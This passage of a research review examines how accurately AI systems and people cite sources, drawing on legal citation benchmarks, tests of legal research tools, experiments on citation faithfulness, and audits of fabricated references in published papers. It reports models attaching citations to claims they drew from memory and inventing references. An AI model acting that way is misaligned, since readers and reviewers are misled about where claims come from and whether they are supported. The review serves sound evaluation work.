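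The answer key can also include cases unrelated to the question. One sample question is about proof that a defendant in New Hampshire intended to distribute drugs. Its key includes 135 S. Ct. 1609, *Rodriguez v. United States*, a decision about how long police may prolong a traffic stop. A model that cited *Rodriguez* by its number in the official reports, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit, because the scoring compares the numbers as text.

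Another problem is that the models could write at most 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Suppose an opinion cites 40 cases and a model names 10 of them with no mistakes. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%, so its F₁ is 40, even though a lawyer would be very pleased with the answer.

In ordinary use, a person needs a few cases that support the argument, so the model can choose ones it can recall reliably, and it can often search for them too. This freedom probably explains most of the contrast with the ChatGPT experiment, in which even GPT-5.1 named real cases more than 93% of the time. The low scores in *LegalCiteBench* still show that a model's memory cannot replace a database when a lawyer needs one particular citation.

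The high scores for case verification are also somewhat suspect. The sample question names the correct case in its first sentence and a wrong one in its last, so a model can answer by detecting that the names differ. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether models admit that they don't know. In answers that scored 40 or less on the recall and matching tasks, 20 of the 21 models named a specific citation or case more than 94% of the time. This measure is harsh, since it would include the perfect ten-case answer above. The prompts had also told the models to list cases directly. When Chen and colleagues told three small models not to guess, Llama 3.1 8B declined to give a citation 37% of the time, Qwen3-14B 30% and Mistral-7B only 2%, but their citations were no more accurate than before.

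### When none of the available authorities is right

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested newer models on a related problem, in which a lawyer asks for a case to support a proposition that no court has adopted. The right response is to say that no such case exists.

Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case but omits the description of its holding, which the model picks from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer to 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

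Of the six chatbot-style models, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to pick a holding when none of the options was correct, but it still did so in 38% of those questions. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, did so in 86%, and GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 fell in between. On the original questions, which always had a correct option, Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time. A good score on questions that have a correct option is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond when there is none.

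Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct answer, while no chatbot-style model did so in more than 8%. When a model wrongly chooses "none of these", a lawyer has to search the database again, but a wrong holding can end up in a brief.

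These results are among the few for models released in the second half of 2026, but they come from companies' cheaper models running with little reasoning. The test was also multiple choice, so it measures how often a model chooses the wrong authority, not how often it would invent a citation in a draft.

### Legal research products

Legal publishers responded to the problem of invented cases by building tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which they promoted as avoiding hallucinations. Stanford HAI pointed out that the publishers had provided no hard evidence for this and had not defined "hallucination" precisely.

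Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, fixing their plan before they collected the answers. They put more than 200 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4. Some were ordinary research questions, while others depended on a particular state or a recent change in the law. Some contained a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage decision in which she joined the majority.

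The hallucination rate, which covers false statements of law and unsupported citations, was 17% for both Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It refused to answer, or answered without a valid source, on more than 60% of the questions, and Magesh and colleagues classed these responses as incomplete. More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore hallucinated, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of all questions accurately. For Westlaw's tool, which answered 42% accurately, the share was also more than two in five.

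Thomson Reuters objected that the study's questions were unlike those its customers usually ask, and said its own testing had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate. LexisNexis said it had promised sound links to real cases, not perfect answers. The Thomson Reuters objection is partly valid, because Magesh and colleagues chose many questions to be difficult, and error rates would probably be lower in typical use. But outsiders could not examine the test behind the company's 90% figure. The study tested 2024 versions of the products, and both companies have updated them since.

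### Surveys of state law

A later test examined comparisons of all 50 states' laws on one subject, a task that both publishers advertise. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. The correct answers came from a 200-page comparison of state laws that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year.

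Afane and colleagues compared the survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI with STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop. STARA first divides a state's code into provisions and adds the definitions and cross-references that each depends on. A language model then identifies the relevant provisions, and the system uses them to produce an answer with citations. STARA takes about 50 minutes to search all 50 states for each question.

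| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Of the two commercial tools Afane and colleagues tested, Westlaw AI gave too many false positives, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. For instance, Westlaw AI listed 41 states as defining "employer" differently from federal law, when those states repeat the federal definition. Westlaw AI also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation from theirs, while Lexis+ AI allowed 5,000. Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states it searched at once. When the researchers repeated 24 of its answers using a three-state search instead of a full survey,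 12 changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

#### What the attorneys missed

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that were counted as wrong in the attorneys' comparison. Afane and colleagues read the statutes and found that in 135 of these cases STARA was right and the attorneys had missed the law. Many of the missed laws cover when a state lets people keep overpaid benefits. For California, the attorneys listed only financial hardship as a ground, but the state's code also allows a waiver when repayment would be unfair or when the employer caused the overpayment. In Michigan, they missed nine provisions.

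These corrections raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores, because the tools made too many errors to review and their answers were long. The comparison is therefore unfair, but the missing correction can't account for much of the gap. The 135 omissions are about 8% of the questions. If Westlaw AI had answered "yes" to every one of them, its accuracy would have risen from 58% to about 66%. Only 97 of Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were marked wrong in the attorneys' comparison, so it must have missed at least 38 of the omitted laws. Its corrected score could be no higher than about 68%, and might be below its original 64%.

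The attorneys' comparison did not cite the underlying statutes, which made its omissions hard to notice. STARA's answers cited the statutes, so the researchers could check them one by one.

#### From wrong answers to wrong citations

The test scored answers, so these percentages don't measure citation precision. A tool can give the right answer and cite the wrong section. Westlaw AI correctly said that Alabama may deduct food-stamp debts, but it also cited irrelevant provisions. When a tool wrongly says that no such law exists, there may be no citation to check.

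Wrong "yes" answers are more informative, because no statute the tool cites for them can support them. About half of Westlaw AI's "yes" answers were wrong according to the attorneys' comparison. Even if the tool had found all 135 omitted laws, roughly two in five would still be wrong. On the food-stamp question, 21 "yes" answers were wrong according to the comparison, and 20 of those were in fact wrong. Westlaw AI had treated real statutes, often on a related subject such as deductions for child support, as if they covered food stamps.

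STARA made some of the same mistakes. It cited a Michigan law that lets the state share information with the federal food-stamp program as if the law allowed deductions. Many of its remaining errors came from expired rules. For another question, it cited a Michigan formula for calculating benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000. The formula is still printed in the code, so a reader who opened the link would find it.

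This was only one, difficult area of law. Lawyers have described similar problems elsewhere, but only anecdotally. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Demir notes that courts have also begun to see filings with unchecked propositions from a Westlaw AI tool.

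### The Vals comparison with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reached a more favorable conclusion in its October 2025 report on legal research, *VLAIR*. It put 200 research questions to ChatGPT and to Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, three products from smaller companies. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any tools except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

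| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

These accuracy figures come from LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The evaluators also scored "authoritativeness", which is whether relevant and valid sources supported the answer. The three legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%, and all four did better than the lawyers.

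The 76% score combined the relevance, validity, strength and sufficiency of the sources, so it is not the share of citations that supported their claims. An answer could lose points for relying on a real but minor source as well as for citing a false one. The evaluators worked from model answers, so they did not have to research each question from scratch. They saw the answers without links to the products' private databases, because the links would have revealed which product generated each answer. The lawyers lost some points because their short answers left out details in the model answer.

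The results may also favor AI because Vals AI tested only products whose makers agreed and let them withdraw before publication, which companies with poor scores had a reason to do. LawNext reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex, the third large provider, withdrew before the results came out. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

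OpenAI and the three smaller vendors let Vals AI test their products, and law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions and reference answers. Vals AI disclosed that at least one of the tested companies was its customer. The blind scoring gives some protection against bias in the scores, but not against bias in which products were tested.

Neither the AI tools nor the lawyers did well on the study's one 50-state survey. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources. In a regulation or a brief, so few citations would leave most of the 50 statements without support a reader could check.

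### What the tests have in common and what they leave out

Access to a legal database reduces invented citations, but misstatements of the law remained in every test that checked for them. Results differ on how much a specialized product helps. Magesh and colleagues found that legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without retrieving sources. A year later, Vals AI found no difference in accuracy between legal products and a version of ChatGPT that could search the web, and only a six-point difference in the quality of sources. Web search may have removed much of the difference, though the two studies tested different legal products.

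Nearly every system had difficulty comparing the laws of several states. In the Vals study, average scores were 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score did not fall. This matters for regulators and legislative staff, who often survey other states' laws before writing their own.

None of these studies reports citation precision for a current version of Westlaw's or LexisNexis's tools. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers from 2024 products, Afane and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers, and Vals AI could not publish results for either company. Of these studies, only the ChatGPT experiment used complete legal documents, and it checked only whether the cases were real. To fill the most obvious gap, researchers could have a current legal product draft a brief and then check every citation for support.

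Williams identifies two further omissions. Existing studies count errors without grading their severity, so a slightly wrong date can weigh as much as a misstated holding that the whole argument depends on. They also don't measure how likely a lawyer is to notice an error before filing. Checking every citation won't catch some errors, such as the omission of a binding decision that goes against the client, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the research.

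The definition of support is also unsettled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should ask whether the source justifies the claim for the court, date and stage of the case in question. The expired Michigan formula would fail such a test even though the code contains it word for word. Error rates for legal products could be higher under this stricter standard than any reported so far.

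## Whether models use the sources they cite

The tests described so far compare a finished statement with its source. They can't show whether the model took the statement from that source or produced it from memory.

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool how long a company has to appeal a penalty. The answer, 30 days, appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model writes it down. The tool has also fetched the regulation, which sets the same deadline, so the model cites it. The lawyer checks the regulation and finds the deadline there. The citation is correct, but it is misleading about where the answer came from, because the model would have written "30 days" even if the regulation had set a different deadline.

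Answering from memory does no harm until the agency amends the rule. If the agency shortens the period from 30 days to 20 after the model's training ends, a model that relies on the fetched regulation will write "20 days". A model that relies on its memory will still write "30 days" and cite either the current text, which gives 20, or an outdated copy, which gives 30.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

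Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished correct citations from faithful ones, a distinction that later work builds on. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that causally influenced the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about Germany's capital, with two retrieved documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can answer without the documents might cite the first, and that citation would be correct but unfaithful. It might also cite the second, just because the word "Berlin" appears there. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to support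 the answer.

A faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look alike, so the researchers used an indirect test. If a model cites what it used, adding irrelevant text to other passages should not change its citations. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations, real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase that the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, to the end of a different passage and asked again.

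In an example from the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. After the researchers appended "Carl Weathers" to an article on President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that article too.

Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% if the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it. The abstract presents 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, which overstates the finding. These rates come from documents altered to prompt a false citation, and the two original passages may well have informed the *Rocky* answer. The experiment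 does show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with nothing planted. Planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the claim was that Heath Ledger played the Joker, and the model switched its citation from an article on Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

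Khan and Bhuyan concede that the model may have been following its instructions. They had prompted it to answer only from the passages, and the passage did contain the words once they had added them.

### When the source contradicts the model's memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, got closer to the origin of the statement itself by making the source and the model's memory disagree. Their main test used 800 questions and had four steps:

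1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. Software found a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages.
3. The software replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and their titles. By default, a false year was 18–40 years from the true one.
4. The model answered the same question again from the altered passages.

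Abbas and colleagues classed the claim as drawn from the passages if the new answer gave the false number, and as drawn from memory if it gave the original number. They discarded answers that gave neither number, most answers that gave both, and any question that itself contained the number.

In one case, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The 7-billion-parameter model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. In another case, it followed the altered passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967.

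| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Claims drawn from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims they drew from memory, about the same share as for claims they drew from the passages. A reader therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation where a claim had come from. The two smallest models often left out citations.

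These citations were also wrong, since none of the passages still contained the number the model gave, and a reader who opened them could have noticed. In ordinary use, the passages usually agree with what the model remembers, so citing them while answering from memory would produce citations that are correct but unfaithful. The experiment can't measure how often that happens, because it can tell whether a claim came from the passage or from memory only when the two conflict. A model that follows an altered passage may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

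Abbas and colleagues tested a small program trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims a model made from memory from those it took from a passage. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it wrote from memory. But in this experiment the cited passages no longer agreed with those claims, so a simpler explanation is that the program overlooked a changed number.

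The results also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. When they moved it by only 2–5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model drew 4.6% of its claims from memory and the largest Qwen model drew 8.5%. When they moved it by 120–200 years, the shares rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures how often models sensibly reject an absurd date. The results for small changes are probably the better guide to how models handle amended laws, since an amendment usually replaces one plausible figure with another.

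### How far the result carries to frontier systems

Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to rely on memory more often, so the problem may grow with model size. But the Llama model relied on memory more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so training matters as well.

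Newer systems usually follow a document that contradicts their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a 2026 paper, reports that in a single exchange GPT-5.5 did so 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. But GPT-5.5's rate fell to 84.0% in a conversation of several turns, and Gemini's fell to 11.8% under a prompt that appealed to the model's own knowledge.

A model can also mention the conflict in its answer. The largest Qwen model did this in about a quarter of its cases. In one, it gave the altered year for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, 2029, and added that the date might be an error. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that Gemini and two open models noted conflicts in their reasoning substantially more often than in the explanation they gave the user.

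All these figures concern answers, not citations, so the 89–100% result still applies only to small models. The evidence suggests that frontier systems override their sources less often in simple settings, but users may not know when this happens.

### How one model decides to cite

In the experiments above, researchers inferred a model's behavior from its output. Van Dort and Heuss instead examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, which Abbas and colleagues later tested, to see how the decision to cite arises.

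They ran each question twice. For the capital of Uganda, one run included the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only for information it had taken from it. The researchers then copied the model's internal signals at one point in one run into the other run, a technique called activation patching. After each copy, they measured *L*, the model's preference for writing an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

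$$
\text{score}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}
$$

They copied signals from the relevant run into the irrelevant one and scored how much this restored the preference for citing, with 1 meaning fully and 0 meaning not at all.

Many components contributed to the decision to cite, and none controlled it alone. An early and important step was matching the name "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, but changing the signal at its word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The signals at the point where the model produces its answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They concluded that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering instead of following from it. Consistent with this, strengthening the components involved by 20%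 restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct.

The study covers one small model, and most of the work used a single short document per question. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so their conclusion that answering and citing are separate is partly an inference. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects from the questions. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that does not name its capital, to see whether the model cites it just because it mentions Uganda.

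If models do rely on matching names, that is a particular problem for law. The old and new versions of a regulation usually have the same title and section number, so models can't tell them apart by name.

### Whether a reader needs more than support

One can object that it doesn't matter to the reader whether a model used the source it cites. Lawyers often know a rule first and look up the citation afterwards, and judges don't mind. A judge needs a source that supports the statement, and the test by Rashkin and colleagues requires only that.

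In the 2025 version of their paper, Wallat and colleagues argue instead that a statement drawn from the model's memory should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. That would be honest but of little use in a legal brief, where the reader needs a source they can open.

The objection is correct for facts that don't change. The "rational connection" phrase in *State Farm* will always be on page 43 of the volume, so a reader who finds it there has confirmed the quotation, regardless of where the model got it.

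A recently amended rule is harder. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. Until the end of 2024, a tenant could object to the termination of a lease only in a letter signed by hand. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough.

Prior and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 115 questions about such amendments, which were made after both models were trained. A language model graded the answers.

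| What the model could consult | ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 applied the right version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but its memory | 14% | 5% |
| The web | 17% | 56% |
| Only provisions in force on the relevant date | 73–75% | 70–71% |

Web search hardly helped ChatGPT-5.1. Searching was optional for the model, so it is unclear from the score whether it ignored what it found or never searched. Both models are also out of date.

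Suppose a model tells a tenant in February 2025 that only a signed letter is acceptable. If it cites the current section, a reader who opens it will find that it does not support the advice. If it cites an outdated copy, the citation supports the advice, but the advice is still wrong. Knowing whether the model used its source would not help in the second case, because a model that faithfully read the outdated copy would give the same advice.

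The reader needs support from the version that applied on the relevant date. This is not always the newest one, because the law in force when the events occurred generally governs, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains. The right version can also be hard to find. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) point out in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that records of amendments are seldom complete, so a replaced document can appear to be in force.

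If that condition is also met, support is enough for a reader who opens every source. Whether the model used the source matters more to someone who checks only a sample or is choosing a tool. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a source that agrees will tend to pick an outdated copy over the current text when both are available, because the outdated copy matches its answer. Adding the new law to the database might not fix this. An office could test for the problem directly by adapting the method of Abbas and colleagues, using real amendments instead of false dates. It would give the tool the old text of a rule, then the new text, and check whether the answer changes.

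## Audits of published references and the human error rate

An error rate for AI citations is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. People also miscite sources, and medical researchers have been measuring how often since the 1980s.

### How often people miscite

Researchers usually pick references from published articles, open each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. They call a mismatch a "quotation error", even if the sentence quotes nothing. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. A 1985 study found one in an article that described memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. In a minor error, a detail is wrong, such as "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

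*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies of quotation accuracy, covering 7,321 references, and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error and 11.9% had a major one. The update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations, and its estimates were lower, at 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

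Most of the older figures divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate because articles often cite the same reference more than once. If an article cites 50 references 78 times in all and gets 13 of those citations wrong, its error rate is 26% per reference but 17% per citation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per citation, they got 17.0% and found no trend over the four decades, so the drop does not mean that writers became more careful. Mogull (2017) had made a similar correction in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* and got 14.5%.

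The true error rate may be somewhat higher than 16.9%. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to assume how often articles cited each reference, and those studies averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Results vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

The total includes "secondary" quotations, which cite a source that repeats someone else. By that rule, a brief that credits *State Farm* with the "rational connection" phrase without mentioning *Burlington Truck Lines* contains an error. Few lawyers would consider that error serious, but in an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message and only 5% were negligible. If the major error rate is 8% and errors are independent, an article with 40 citations has about a 4% chance of containing no major error.

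Error rates seem no lower in other fields. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals 'wrong or misleading'* describes a study of citations drawn at random from 500 articles. It found that 8.5% of the citations were unsubstantiated and another 3.6% were partly unsubstantiated. *History's Footnote Problem* (Douma, 2023) discusses a study that found a similar overall error rate, about a quarter, in history journals. Douma, a historian, thought this rate was high but not improbable.

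### The missing figure for law

We found no comparable study of law reviews or court briefs. The closest of the 46 medical studies covered mental health policy documents.

Law reviews have student editors who check that each footnote supports the text, a safeguard most journals lack. The Volokh Conspiracy's *At Least One Cheer for Law Reviews* calls these editors meticulous, but they still miss errors. Fagan, Liebman and West complained to the *Washington University Law Quarterly* that a note about their report on death penalty cases contained three clear misstatements that its editors should have caught. Fagan, Liebman and West were defending their own work, and an error rate cannot be calculated from three errors in one article.

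Lawyers make mistakes with sources. The Department of Labor attorneys overlooked 135 state laws, and citation-checking software has found errors in briefs that predate language models. The medical error rate is the best available substitute for a legal one, but the legal rate could be higher, because lawyers write briefs to persuade, often under a deadline. It could also be lower, because a brief, unlike most journal articles, has an opponent with a reason to look for bad citations.

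### Invented references in published papers

All of these studies concern real sources. Invented sources were rare before language models, though Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation that came before a federal court in Puerto Rico in 2009.

The best-known audit of invented references appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined papers published since January 2023 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the 2.47 million papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it indexes.

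CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the reference as the paper gave it. If the two differed too much, and the discrepancy did not pass filters for harmless differences, the software searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated, while one that existed but had the wrong identifier counted as a reference error.

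The team classed 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Such references appeared in 1 of every 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 by early 2026. About 91% of the software's flags were correct, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms.

The software may have missed many more false references. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate what share of them the software caught. The software also skipped the 23% of references without an identifier, and an invented article is less likely to have one.

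The procedure did not include reading the sentence that cited the reference, so it would have passed the Korsakoff citation, because those sources exist. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations to real work are the bigger problem and much harder to detect (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references*, 2026).

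#### Other audits

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Its software flagged 2,530 citations whose titles it could not match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for them by hand. More than half were real academic works, and another fifth pointed to websites and similar sources. That left 739 invalid citations, of which 603 were untraceable and the rest had wrong details.

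The share of papers with an invalid citation stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier cases show that people also produce untraceable references. For example, one paper at a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT came out, cited an article that does not appear in the proceedings given in the citation.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a smaller check that *Nature* ran with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software. The software ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious. They found that 65 of the 100, or 1.6% of the whole sample, cited at least one source that appeared not to exist.

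Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match the titles of 111 million references from four archives. They measured how much the share without a match had risen from its level before language models, rather than judging references individually. Subtracting the earlier level accounts for typing errors and obscure sources, which also caused failed matches before language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. They estimated that the four archives had 146,932 invented references for 2025.

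| Audit | What it counted | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | references with a PubMed identifier that no database contained | 0.22% of papers |
| Xu and colleagues | untraceable or seriously misdescribed works, confirmed by hand | 1.61% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | apparently nonexistent works, confirmed by hand | at least 1.6% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | unmatched titles above the earlier level | 0.21–1.91% of references (August) |

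The figures in the first and last rows differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in three years. They did not require references to have an identifier, which probably explains much of the difference. Anything else that made titles harder to match would also raise their estimate, such as recent works not yet indexed, though a final search of Google Scholar should have caught many of those. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rough estimate of the total. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

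### What models produce on request

Xu and colleagues also tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and extracted 331,809 citations from the answers. Their software could not verify 50.3% of them. A hand check of 400 of these unverified citations confirmed that 392 were invalid.

The failure rate ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. It also rose with the stated publication date, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which the models had seen little of in training.

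These rates are much higher than the 6.57% for GPT-5.1's legal citations. Each model had to supply 30 references on a narrow subject, even if it could produce fewer real ones. Half of the runs had web search switched on, with no consistent benefit. However, Xu and colleagues accessed the models through another company's service and warn that the search setting may not have worked as it does in the vendors' own products. The test is therefore weak evidence about current research agents, whose links mostly lead to real pages.

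### Fabrication and lack of support

Fabricated citations are far more common in GPT-5.1's legal drafts than in published papers, so the common defense that humans make mistakes too is a poor one for fabrication. The *Lancet* audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, or about one in 100,000 references, at roughly 39 checked references per paper. GPT-5.1 invented about one legal citation in 15. The comparison is unfair to the model because authors and editors had checked the published papers to some extent, while nobody had checked the model's drafts. But checking is unlikely to account for a gap that large, because a person who works from sources they have found has little need to invent one.

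The defense is much stronger for unsupported citations. People get about 17% of citations wrong in some way. In the *DealsFlow* reports, 16% of cited claims lacked full support. Of the 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the best failed on 23% of statements and the worst on 76%. The best systems come close to the human rate, and the others are well above it.

The scoring rules differ too. Jergas and Baethge describe a sentence that said psychiatrists had long debated some question and cited a few examples of the debate. They accepted the citation, although the examples did not show that the debate was long, and they believe most studies were equally lenient. Many of the AI tests would have rejected the citation. None of these studies had people and models write on the same subject and scored both by the same rule, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

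Given the two rates, reviewers could reasonably assume that the sources in a person's draft existed and spend their time checking what each one said, a check that human work already needed. For a model's draft, they also need to check that each source exists.

### How false references spread

Once a false reference is in print, other writers can copy it. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a well-known article on image recognition, "AugMix", under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on the website that hosts the article. They also surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. The respondents were volunteers and may have understated their bad habits.

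Invented references spread in the same way, and they are hard to recognize. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on a urological operation in which 18 of 30 checked references were false. Each one fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Review removes few of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had neither corrected nor otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the *Lancet* audit.

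Google Scholar makes the problem worse by creating entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them. Their software counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed any invented reference that had already spread to several papers.

A false reference could reach a government document by this route even if nobody at the agency used AI. Suppose a model invents a study of school meals, and the author of a review article leaves it in. Two later papers copy the reference from the review. An official writing a report on child nutrition finds it in one of those papers and looks it up in Google Scholar, which shows an entry with three citing papers. The official concludes the study is real and cites it. The next person to look it up will find four citing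 documents, including the government report.
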